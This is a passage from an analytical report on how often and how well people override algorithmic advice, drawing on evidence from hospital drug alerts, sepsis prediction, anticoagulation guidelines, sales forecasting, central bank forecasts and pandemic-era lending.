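People could also plausibly learn to ignore useful alerts after seeing many useless ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a Korean study, found that only 7.3% of 382 reviewed alerts were clinically relevant, although the researchers had chosen types that doctors often overrode. A doctor who dismisses 100 such alerts unread is right about 93 times. If injuries follow the other seven at the Boston rate of 16.5%, she will see about one injury, perhaps days later and in a patient who was already very ill, so dismissing alerts will seem safe to her.

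A doctor who overrides alerts without checking them is behaving sensibly up to a point, because checking takes time. When only 7.3% of alerts are real, checking them all is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a check. Some misses certainly are that bad, but the doctor can't tell which without reading the alert.

Ancker and colleagues mention another possibility, *probability matching*, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it is right. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are correct and a doctor responds to 10 without reading any closely. On average, she will respond to one correct alert and miss nine.

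High override rates alone don't prove alert fatigue, however. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. They point out that fatigued doctors should dismiss all kinds of alert at similar rates. The Boston doctors overrode about 97% of dose and kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so they must have been paying some attention. Yet when they did override alerts about older patients, reviewers thought they were wrong in six cases out of seven, so doctors can override a type of alert rarely and still do it poorly.

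Besides making certain alerts impossible to override, a hospital can remove useless alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed such alerts.

### Emergency departments and the pandemic

Evidence on how haste affects overrides in emergency departments is thin. A review by Poly and colleagues includes a study by Ahn and colleagues in which doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. Haste could explain the difference, but so could doctors' reasonable judgment that a single emergency dose is less risky than weeks of treatment. The review also lists 59.6% and 40.4% of these overrides as appropriate, but these figures are hard to rely on because they add up to exactly 100% and so may be shares of a single total.

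The Korean study ran from August 2019 to June 2020, which includes the first months of the pandemic. Its 7.3% figure covers the whole period, so it can't show whether overrides got better or worse when the virus arrived.

### Sepsis warnings that doctors confirm or dismiss

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early antibiotics save lives. Prediction models now scan hospital records for signs of it. Unlike drug alerts, their warnings have no fixed rule linking a patient's data to the danger, and a doctor may see nothing wrong when one appears.

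The best records come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins deployed in five hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised 31,591 alerts. It caught 82% of sepsis cases and falsely flagged only about 5% of patients without sepsis. Yet about three in four alerts were false because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, and even a good model raises many false alerts when the condition is rare.

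Doctors entered a verdict on 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. The hospitals' records later showed which patients had met the criteria for sepsis, so the accuracy of the doctors' verdicts can be estimated. The rounded figures were calculated from published totals and percentages.

| Patient, judged afterwards | Doctor confirmed sepsis | Doctor did not confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had sepsis | 5,388 | about 2,200 |
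| Did not have sepsis | about 5,300 | about 15,400 |

If a failure to confirm counts as an override, the doctors overrode about 75% of the false alerts (h) and about 29% of the true ones (f). They made seven good overrides for every bad one. That ratio is far better than the one for outpatient drug alerts, but missing a case of sepsis could well be more than seven times as harmful as briefly treating someone who doesn't have it.

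Doctors were more likely to dismiss a true alert when the patient lacked the usual symptoms or was seriously ill in other ways. An early warning should be most useful for these patients. Doctors also dismissed more true alerts in the evening and at night, even after the researchers allowed for how patients presented. Fatigue or a crowded department may explain this, though the records don't measure either directly. Emergency doctors, who dealt with the system most, were less likely than others to dismiss true alerts, which is evidence that a busy setting doesn't always make overrides worse.

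*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, but doctors probably confirm the clearest cases fastest, so some of the difference may be due to which patients got a fast response.

Another widely used model, the sepsis model from the hospital record software supplier Epic, did much worse. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, its reported accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect that a doctor was already worried. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13%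 of the model's alerts in 2023, but ignoring an alert does little harm if it mostly repeats what the doctor already suspects.

More recent results for Epic's model are better. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compared mortality among all inpatients after a health system made the model visible to clinicians in August 2024 with the rate expected from earlier data. Mortality was 1.21%, while the expected rate was 1.82%. That would mean about 87 lives saved among 14,254 hospital stays in four months, which is perhaps too large an effect to attribute to a sepsis alert. Sepsis was also less common than before, so these patients may have been healthier than earlier ones.

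Better alerts can also reduce dismissals. In *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), two emergency departments added a language model that read clinical notes whenever their existing sepsis model was uncertain. The share of alerts that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, and patients did not wait longer for antibiotics. This probably means fewer false alarms, but the alerts may also have matched clinicians' judgments more often because the notes they wrote reflected their suspicions.

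Whether a dismissal was wrong depends partly on what counts as sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres about when they would treat patients described in written cases, and compared their answers with the standard definition of sepsis onset. A doctor who rejects an alert may be disagreeing, perhaps rightly, with that definition. Successful treatment can also make a correct alert look false, since early antibiotics may prevent the organ failure that would have confirmed it.

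*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced sepsis alerts. It compared having alerts with having none, so it measured the value of the advice, as the child-protection trial did. Such studies don't show whether doctors should be free to dismiss the alerts.

### Departures from a stroke guideline

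Abaluck and colleagues used randomised trials rather than expert reviewers to estimate the harm of overrides. They studied atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Untreated patients have about a 5% risk of stroke each year. Blood thinners, mainly warfarin at the time, cut that risk by about two-thirds but more than double the risk of major bleeding.

Since 2006, American guidelines have recommended basing treatment decisions on the CHADS2 score, a simple algorithm. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. A higher score means a stronger case for treatment. A 78-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure, for example, scores 3.

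Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, followed 113,000 newly diagnosed patients and nearly 5,800 doctors in the American veterans' health system from 2002 to 2013. They searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the guideline's risk score, to separate doctors who didn't know of the guideline from those who knew it and departed from it. After that first mention, prescription rates fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-risk patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-risk ones. Doctors who knew of the guideline still went against it in more than 40% of cases.

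Some of those departures could have been broken legs in Meehl's sense, cases where the doctor knew something relevant that the score left out. To check, the researchers used data from eight randomized trials to estimate how much the drug helped different kinds of patient. The estimated reduction in strokes ranged from about 3 percentage points for patients near the low end to about 6 for those near the high end. The score accounted for half of this variation, so doctors had plenty of room to improve on it by noticing other things.

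On the whole, doctors chose patients for treatment about as well as a lottery would have. If they had treated the same number of patients but picked those with the highest scores, they would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed caused. A better score that used all the trial findings would have raised the gain to 22%. Telling every doctor about the existing score, without getting them to follow it, would have gained only 1%.

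These estimates depend on the drug working in veterans as it did in the trials, and on doctors not responding to something the trials never recorded. A doctor might rightly withhold warfarin from a patient who keeps falling, or who won't take the pills reliably. The researchers added measures of the risks of falls and bleeding and the likelihood of taking medicine as prescribed, and these explained very little of what doctors did. The doctors may still have known something else, but it would have to be common, important and missing from very detailed records.

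Doctors often cite fear of bleeding as their reason for not prescribing blood thinners. A bleed after a prescription seems more like the doctor's doing than a stroke in an untreated patient, which seems to result from the disease. Reviews of overridden drug alerts similarly check for injuries from drugs that patients received, but rarely for illness that a withheld drug would have prevented.

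## Forecasts adjusted by hand, in calm and in crisis

Companies that forecast their sales can check whether a human override helped more easily than courts or hospitals can. Courts never learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved, and hospitals seldom learn whether a withheld drug would have helped. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, a company's software forecasts sales of 600 units, a planner raises the figure to 650, and customers then buy 580. The company has all three figures on file, so it can see that the planner increased the error from 20 units to 70. A large company may produce thousands of such records a month.

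Every forecast can be compared with actual sales, but the comparison is imperfect. A forecast can change the sales it was meant to predict, since a company that expects low demand may stock too little or start a campaign to raise demand. Sales figures also leave out customers who wanted to buy but found an empty shelf.

### Forecast value added

*Forecast value added* is the amount by which an adjustment reduces the error. If S is the software's forecast, F the final forecast and A the actual sales, it equals

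|A − S| − |A − F|.

The result is positive only when the planner moves the forecast in the right direction by less than twice the amount needed. If the software's figure is 30 units too low, adding fewer than 60 improves it, while subtracting any makes it worse. Planners can therefore misjudge the size of a change quite badly and still help if they get the direction right.

In this made-up example, the software has forecast sales of 100 for each of five products:

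| Final forecast | Actual sales | Error before → after adjustment | Forecast value added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 150 | 50 → 30 | +20 |
| 150 | 130 | 30 → 20 | +10 |
| 90 | 80 | 20 → 10 | +10 |
| 170 | 130 | 30 → 40 | −10 |
| 140 | 90 | 10 → 50 | −40 |

Three of the five adjustments helped, but the total error rose from 140 to 150, mostly because one adjustment was in the wrong direction. Counting successful adjustments can therefore lead to a different conclusion than averaging the errors. Companies can also calculate the figure separately for each person or department that changes a forecast, which Doherty (2024) describes as a way to cut wasted effort.

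### Four companies

In the best-known study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: makers of medicines, food and cleaning products, and a national retailer. In each company, software forecast sales of every product from its past sales, and then staff reviewed the forecasts, usually in a meeting of people from sales, marketing and production.

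*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same companies, reports that the manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer's planners changed only 8% in one product group and 14% in another, perhaps because they had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week.

At the three manufacturers, adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. The gain was modest because raising forecasts increased the error, which offset part of the large reduction from lowering them. The table shows errors before and after adjustment, as percentages of actual sales.

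| Adjustment | Average error | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers raised the forecast | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers lowered the forecast | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer raised the forecast | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer lowered the forecast | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

When the manufacturers raised forecasts, the median error fell slightly but the average error grew much larger, so a minority of the raised forecasts must have been far too high.

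The overall average gain of 3.6 points can be calculated from the table. The manufacturers raised 4,013 forecasts, losing 10.5 points on average, and lowered 3,392, gaining 20.3 on average. If they had made only the downward changes, the average gain across all 7,405 forecasts would have been about 9 points. Fildes and Goodwin say it would have been over 20, but this appears to be the average for the lowered forecasts alone.

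Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because they make forecasts that are too high look worse than forecasts that are too low by the same amount. A forecast of 150 when sales are 50 is wrong by 200%, while a forecast of 50 when sales are 150 is wrong by only 67%, although both miss by 100 units. But this can't account for the whole contrast, because the manufacturers' planners also moved forecasts in the wrong direction more often when they raised them (34% of the time) than when they lowered them (28%).

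Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference to optimism. Planners hear about a coming promotion from the colleagues who designed it and expect too much from it. Lowering a forecast means accepting unwelcome news, so people probably do it only when the evidence is good.

Larger adjustments also tended to be better. Manufacturers' upward changes were in the right direction 74% of the time when they were above the median size, compared with 55% for smaller ones. Making a large change takes some confidence, because senior managers may ask about it if it goes wrong. Small changes often seem to have had no particular reason.

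The comparison is partly unfair to the retailer, whose results look terrible, because its planners often set forecasts to avoid empty shelves rather than to predict sales. They raised them to the level of stock that would cover all but the most extreme demand. However, the retailer had never decided how often it was willing to run out, so it couldn't tell whether the extra stock was worth its cost.

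People find it hard to keep predicting likely sales separate from the aim of keeping products in stock. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports an experiment with 313 participants, over 85% of them experienced forecasters. Participants tended to forecast too high during promotions when the company aimed to have its products almost always in stock. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, a high availability target raised forecasts even when people were told to predict the most likely sales and earned more for accuracy.

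The quality of the software also matters. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software or the planners, whether the planners had raised or lowered the forecast. Some of the gain from lowering forecasts therefore came from correcting a poor program, and a better one might have left planners less to correct.

### More data and better software

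*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) provides the broadest evidence so far, applying the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones typically improved it, especially when they were large.

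Fahimnia and colleagues report that improvements in forecast value added ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across datasets. These figures apparently refer to the share of products that improved. An average of "just over half" is therefore a poor guide to any particular company.

More discouragingly, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant facts that the software lacked, even though such facts are the usual reason for letting planners adjust forecasts. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. In a conference talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (2024), Fildes and Goodwin note that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt an adjustment. Bail judges reacted similarly when they jailed more people after a shocking case, although a large forecasting error may at least be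 evidence that the software has stopped working well.

Better software hasn't stopped planners from making unhelpful changes to forecasts. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) covers 30 million daily forecasts that a machine-learning system made for a large European retailer in 2019. Planners made many large upward changes, which were often inaccurate, and fewer large downward ones, which were generally more accurate. On average, the changes did not improve accuracy.

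Researchers have also begun to automate these adjustments. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a language model revises a statistical forecast through a limited set of actions, each of which needs supporting evidence. *JudgeCast* (2026), another automated method, sometimes makes the same mistakes as planners when tested on data from PJM, an American electricity grid. It moves some forecasts in the wrong direction and changes others that were already accurate. When it changed accurate forecasts, the evidence available at the time supported the change, but the outcome happened to be unusually close to the original forecast. Some human adjustments must fail for the same reason, so a single bad result doesn't show that the planner reasoned badly.

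### Why planners keep adjusting

Adjusting forecasts takes a lot of work. The drug company in the four-company study held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin followed a pharmaceutical company over fifteen years. Its managers believed they made extensive use of their software's statistical methods, but they overrode those methods for most of their forecasts, often with worse results.

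One reason is that people can explain almost any movement in a sales graph afterwards. A planner may decide that customers stocked up in March because they expected a price rise. If customers didn't stock up before last year's price rise, the planner can attribute that to high interest rates. Each explanation sounds like knowledge the software lacks, even when the movement was random.

People also adjust forecasts for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Operations staff may want a high forecast to avoid running out of stock, while sales staff may want a low one they can easily beat. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early, then let the rest through once they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting.

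Distrust of software adds to this. In an experiment by Önkal and colleagues, which Fildes and Goodwin describe, people changed a forecast more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a human expert, although the forecasts were identical. The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that rare large errors can also reduce people's trust in software more than they should.

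### An online grocer in 2020

*Algorithm aversion during disruptions* (Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to overrides at one distribution centre of a European online grocer when the pandemic arrived. The centre's software recommended how much of each product to order by adding the demand expected before delivery to a *safety stock*, a reserve in case demand exceeded the forecast, and subtracting what was already in stock or on its way.

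The safety stock is

s = q·σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of recent forecast errors and q depends on how often the grocer wants the product to be available. For a target of 95%, q is about 1.64. Purchasing managers couldn't easily change the demand forecasts or the stock records, but they could change the safety stock and with it the recommended order.

Wang and colleagues compared 17 fresh fruits and vegetables from October 2018 to September 2019 with 28 products in 2020, including meat, drinks and toiletries. They simulated each product's stock day by day as if the grocer had followed an algorithm instead of its managers' orders. Their main measure was availability, the share of days on which some stock remained after the day's sales.

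They tried three ways of estimating σ. One used the errors of the past 30 days, which they believe was the grocer's existing method. Another, *exponential smoothing*, gives more weight to the latest error ε:

new σ² = (1 − β)·old σ² + β·ε².

The third was GARCH, a more elaborate statistical model of changing volatility.

Suppose σ has been 10 boxes and one day's forecast is wrong by 40. The 30-day method raises σ only to about 12, because the bad day is one of thirty. Smoothing with β = 0.5 raises it to about 29. With a target of 95%, the safety stock would be 20 boxes under the 30-day method and 48 under smoothing. The faster method therefore gives much better protection if the bad day was the start of a bad month.

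Before the pandemic, availability did not differ significantly between the managers' orders and the three algorithms in an overall test (p = 0.92). In a direct comparison, however, availability was 3.3 percentage points higher with the existing algorithm than with the managers' orders.

In 2020, following the existing algorithm would have raised availability by 10.6%, and either of the faster algorithms would have raised it by 16.2%. These are relative increases. In percentage points the gains were 8.9 and 13.6, which implies the following approximate levels:

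| Orders in 2020 | Products available | Days out of stock per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers' actual orders | 84% | 16 |
| Existing 30-day algorithm | 93% | 7 |
| Smoothing or GARCH | 98% | 2 |

The managers generally ordered more than the existing algorithm would have recommended and held about 2.3 more days' worth of stock on average, so they didn't run out from ordering too little overall. The simulation also suggests that following the algorithm would have cut waste by 67%, although the overall tests for stock and waste in 2020 showed no significant differences. If the simulation is right, the managers' extra stock was often of the wrong products or arrived at the wrong time.

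This looks like another case of harmful upward adjustment, but the study probably favours the algorithms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to treat recorded sales as demand, so when a product ran short, the algorithms were tested against less demand than the managers had faced. Suppose 100 customers wanted a product and the grocer stocked 60 and sold out. In the simulation, an algorithm that stocked 61 would count as having met demand, although 39 customers would still have gone without.

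This distortion grows when shortages are common, so it could explain part of the difference between 2020 and the earlier period. It is a form of the selective labels problem, because the managers' decisions determined how much demand anyone could observe.

The simulation also assumes that suppliers would have delivered the same proportion of any order, so a supplier that delivered 70% of a manager's order would have delivered 70% of the algorithm's order too. In a real shortage, a supplier may have a fixed amount to share out, and a manager may order extra for that reason.

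Wang and colleagues also lacked the software's actual recommendations, so they inferred the existing algorithm from an interview and from how closely its simulated orders matched the real ones before the pandemic. The products differed between the two periods, and all the data came from one site. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that managers departed further from the algorithm during the disruption, but weaker evidence on how much this cost.

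Wang and colleagues suggest that the managers lost confidence in the algorithm and had no time to learn how well it was performing, while its developers had no time to improve it. They offer this as a theory for others to test. In their simulation, switching from the 30-day method to smoothing raised availability about half as much as following the existing algorithm did. Smoothing is simple to program, so the grocer could have made that improvement fairly cheaply.

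### Central banks in 2008 and 2020

Economic forecasting seems a better place to find human judgement beating models in a crisis. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* cites substantial evidence that economists can improve a statistical forecast by adjusting it for special events that the model omits.

But central banks rarely have an unadjusted model forecast to compare with the final one. *Central Bank Macroeconomic Forecasting during the Global Financial Crisis* (Alessi, Ghysels and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York makes its forecast. Staff first judge how fast consumption, investment and government spending will grow. They put these figures through models of trade, employment and prices, check whether the results are consistent, and repeat the process until they have a forecast they can defend to senior management. Because staff use their judgement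 from the first step, nobody can separate its effect from that of the models afterwards.

The Bank of England also combines the results of several models with "substantial" judgement, according to a 2024 review by Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that he recommended keeping detailed records of these interventions. Without such records, a central bank can't calculate a measure like forecast value added.

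Central banks' forecasts were noticeably worse during the 2008 recession than before it, despite the use of judgement, according to two assessments cited by Alessi and colleagues. They also cite pre-crisis research in which *factor models*, which reduce many economic series to a few common trends, often beat judgemental forecasts in both expansions and recessions.

*Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) tested factor models on past data and found that they did well in 2008–09. In 2020–21 they forecast economic activity poorly, though they did better on some other variables. The financial crisis was severe, but it still resembled a recession. In the pandemic, governments closed much of the economy within weeks, and the models' historical data contained no close parallel.

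Federal Reserve economists described their models at the time as "substantially unequipped" to deal with disruptions such as social distancing, so they gave the models outside information. The New York and Chicago banks used growth expectations from a survey of professional forecasters. One of the Federal Reserve Board's models used staff projections of how distancing would affect spending, investment and employment. The economists were still making these additions in December 2020.

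This was Meehl's broken-leg case applied to a whole economy. Everybody knew a hugely important fact that the models could not represent, so it is hard to believe that the unaided models would have done better. Like the merchants in the later spare-parts experiment, the economists corrected the models' inputs and used the models to calculate the rest.

Two of the Federal Reserve staff's own judgements in 2020 were too pessimistic, whereas the typical planner errs towards optimism. In September, staff assumed that vaccines would not be widely available until the following autumn (Federal Reserve, 2020), but all American adults were eligible by late April. In December, the Federal Reserve's *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy* (2020) noted that the recovery had slowed by less than staff had projected in October. Two examples don't establish a tendency, but they suggest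 that the optimism of sales departments may not carry over to economists in a pandemic.

Central banks have a different reason for bias, because they are responsible for the inflation they forecast. A forecaster who expects the bank to meet its inflation target will be slow to predict a miss. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) cites work by Charemza and Ladley showing that forecasts by central banks with an inflation target tend to drift towards it. It also describes a worldwide failure to predict the inflation that followed the pandemic.

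### New information and useful feedback

The Federal Reserve's economists had a clear reason to intervene in 2020, while many company planners have none. Laboratory experiments show that people who adjust a forecast without extra information tend to see patterns in random variation and make the forecast worse. Those who know of a specific event, such as a coming promotion, usually improve it, as long as the information is reliable and sales aren't too erratic.

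Recent sales can also be useful, because forecasting software often reacts slowly to them. In the four-company study, adjustments in the same direction as the latest change in sales did best, cutting the median error by 6 percentage points after a rise and by 12 after a fall. The Federal Reserve's *Part 1* (2021) describes unusually fast information that became available in 2020, including weekly counts of new business applications from the Census Bureau.

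*Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* cites a study by Van den Broeke and colleagues in which planners made larger changes to forecasts, and more often raised them, as the sales date approached. These changes didn't consistently improve accuracy.

Good information also goes out of date. A planner who doubled the forecast for flour in March 2020 may have been right, but the software then raised its own forecast as the higher sales were recorded. By May the planner's fixed figure could easily have been less accurate than the software's. *The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021) describes a retail forecasting process in which staff made weekly checks and removed an override once the software had adjusted to the new sales.

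Someone who gets quick feedback should at least notice such mistakes sooner. A weather forecaster who changes tomorrow's computed temperature can check the result tomorrow, while an economist may wait months for a growth figure. Company planners usually wait a few weeks, but in a survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, only 44% of forecasters said they checked whether their changes improved accuracy. The manufacturers' planners don't seem to have learned much from their mistakes. After a change in the wrong direction, a third of their next changes were also in the wrong direction.

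People may keep making harmful adjustments even when they can see the results. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants did so although a display showed that their adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Feedback at work is usually less clear. The grocer's managers could see every day which products had run out, but not what would have happened under the algorithm's orders. After a stock-out, a manager could reasonably conclude that the algorithm's figure would have been even worse and order still more. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) reports that interviewees thought most attempts to adjust a forecast did more harm than good. It suggests that organisations keep the original forecast and compare it with the adjusted one when the results come in.

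Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to adjust a forecast. In a retail field experiment, Revilla and colleagues found that human adjustments helped machine forecasts most when uncertainty was low and the forecast was long-range, and least when uncertainty was high and the forecast was short-range. The first weeks of a crisis fit the second description fairly well. The spare-parts merchants did improve forecasts for new products, which are also very uncertain, but they had information from their suppliers.

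## Lending by people and by models during the pandemic

The pandemic disrupted both the statistics that lenders rely on and grocers' sales forecasts. The online grocer's managers apparently did worse than their algorithm. The main study of lenders in the same period concludes that people coped better than software, but its evidence is weaker than it first appears.

A *credit score* is a number that predicts, from a person's borrowing history, how likely they are to repay a loan. The most common one in the United States is the FICO score. In *automated underwriting*, software uses the score and other facts, such as the applicant's income and the size of the loan, to decide whether to lend and on what terms.

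*When Models Fail* (Khoei 2025) describes how software and people share decisions on American car loans. The dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders. Each lender's software approves the clearly safe applications, rejects the clearly risky ones and passes the rest to a credit analyst. The analyst doesn't see everything behind the software's assessment and judges the case afresh. She may notice that an old bankruptcy is still lowering the score of someone whose finances are now sound, or that an applicant's stated income is implausibly high for their job. She can also make approval depend on a larger down payment, a co-signer or a cheaper car.

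### Loan officers in ordinary times

Bank records from ordinary times suggest that officers' discretion does some good. *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) found that officers used discretion widely, especially for existing customers of medium credit quality. It found no evidence that loans approved this way performed differently from others. If the bank's rules would have refused those borrowers, discretion helped by adding customers who were as reliable as the rest. The result does not cover good borrowers whom officers turned away. *Making Sense of Soft Information* found that loans at an American credit union went bad less often when officers' reports contained more soft information.

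Officers are much weaker at using hard information, the recorded facts that a model can also use. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese small-business lender made between 2011 and 2015, when it had no scoring algorithm. Borrowers all paid nearly the same interest rate, so an officer's main decision was how much to lend. Liu trained a machine-learning model on some of the loans to predict repayment. For the rest, he reassigned the amounts that officers had granted each month, giving the largest to the borrowers the model rated safest. He estimates that this would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

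In the model, 147 variables helped predict repayment, while each officer's decisions reflected only 25 to 56. Officers also overreacted to extreme bad news, such as a sudden drop in cash flow. An extreme figure of this kind appeared in the files of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who didn't. If 10% of all borrowers default, a borrower with such a figure has about a 17% chance of defaulting. That justifies some caution, but officers cut these borrowers' loans by more than the risk warranted.

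Officers could also phone borrowers and look at photographs of their premises. To isolate this soft information, Liu modelled how each officer used the recorded facts and treated whatever the model couldn't explain as the officer's own contribution. That remainder strongly predicted how loans turned out. Striking figures biased how officers read the file, but also led them to gather more soft information.

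*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies loan officers at another Chinese small-business lender who, unlike Liu's, could override an algorithm. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company let its AI decide every application alone. It then brought officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more it could charge risky borrowers. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour before making the final decision.

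The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended rejecting 61% of these loans. They lent an average of 161,846 yuan, compared with the 126,947 the AI recommended, and offered lower interest rates and longer terms than it did. Chen and colleagues put the average profit at 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. But the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans, and the average gain was only 0.21% of the amount lent.

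Many circumstances shifted that gain by more than its own size:

| Circumstance | Change in the officer's contribution (percentage points of the amount lent) |
| --- | --- |
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help repay | +0.46 |
| Officer wrote long notes | +0.37 |
| Officer approved the loan during the two busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
| Officer approved the loan just before or after a holiday | −0.38 |
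| Officer asked to see facts the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same home town | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

In the busiest hours, the officers' average advantage over the AI therefore almost disappeared. Chen and colleagues interpret the largest loss, on borrowers with other loans, as algorithm aversion, because officers should know that the AI is better at complicated cases, but it may simply show that officers are bad at them.

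In July 2024 the company began to base half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of the loans they had approved. Until then, officers had mostly felt pressure to approve many loans. After the change, notes on family support and business prospects added more value, and shared home towns no longer did detectable harm. However, officers lost more value than before when they were tired, behind their colleagues or dealing with complicated cases. The study has no comparison lender, so something else that changed during 2024 may have contributed to these results.

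The average gain of 0.21% is also less certain than these differences. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have repaid equally well on the AI's terms, and that the company would have lent the money elsewhere when the AI recommended a rejection. They also assume that larger loans are no riskier than smaller ones, which probably overstates the officers' gain because most of their extra profit came from larger loans.

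### Car loans on either side of a cut-off

In 2020 credit records became less informative. Renton (2020) explained in *Lenders Are Having Trouble Figuring Out Who is Creditworthy Today* that American borrowers could postpone debt payments without lenders reporting them as late. Someone who had lost her job and stopped paying could therefore keep the same credit score as someone who had never missed a payment. Lenders became far more cautious, making 79,000 personal loans in the week ending 10 May, down from 226,000 in one week in March.

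Khoei asked whether people coped with this change better than software did. She looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of automation suddenly jumps, and found one at Nissan's finance company (720) and two at Volkswagen's (660 and 700). A borrower who scores 721 is hardly a better risk than one who scores 719, but software is more likely to decide the first borrower's application. If defaults also jump at the cut-off, automation is the likely cause. Comparing all automated loans with all manual ones would not show this, because lenders pass the harder cases to people.

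Crossing a cut-off changed the method for only a few borrowers. In Khoei's main estimates, automation was about 8.5 percentage points more common just above the cut-offs before the pandemic, and about 5.6 points more common afterwards. The difference in defaults therefore has to be scaled up:

effect of automation = jump in the default rate / jump in the share of automated loans.

If defaults rise by 0.5 percentage points where automation rises by 5.6, for example, the effect of automation is 0.5/0.056, or about 9 points.

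Khoei applied this method to 179,968 new-car loans from the two years before and the two years after the pandemic began. All the borrowers were within 20 points of a cut-off. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from her published t-statistics.

| Default within | Effect of automation before the pandemic | Change in that effect afterwards | Average default rate in the sample |
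| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | +1.3 points | +3.6 points (−0.7 to 7.9) | 0.3% |
| 24 months | +0.5 points | +9.1 points (1.4 to 16.8) | 1.4% |
| 36 months | +1.6 points | +14.3 points (2.5 to 26.1) | 2.7% |

Before the pandemic, default rates on automated and manual loans did not differ significantly. After it began, automated loans defaulted more than manual ones, although the 12-month result falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The pre-pandemic comparison is very imprecise. At 36 months its margin of error is about 13 points either way, so it could miss even a large difference.

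The later effects are very large compared with the average default rates. They can't apply to automated loans in general, because an extra 14 defaults per 100 automated loans would mean far more defaults than the sample contains. At most, they apply to the few borrowers whose side of the cut-off determined whether a person or a model handled their application.

### When a general fall in defaults looks like a failure of automation

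Khoei checks whether the mix of borrowers changed after the pandemic began, and finds no significant change in their incomes or in how many had a co-signer. She also finds no sign that the two methods were already diverging before 2020. However, neither check rules out another explanation.

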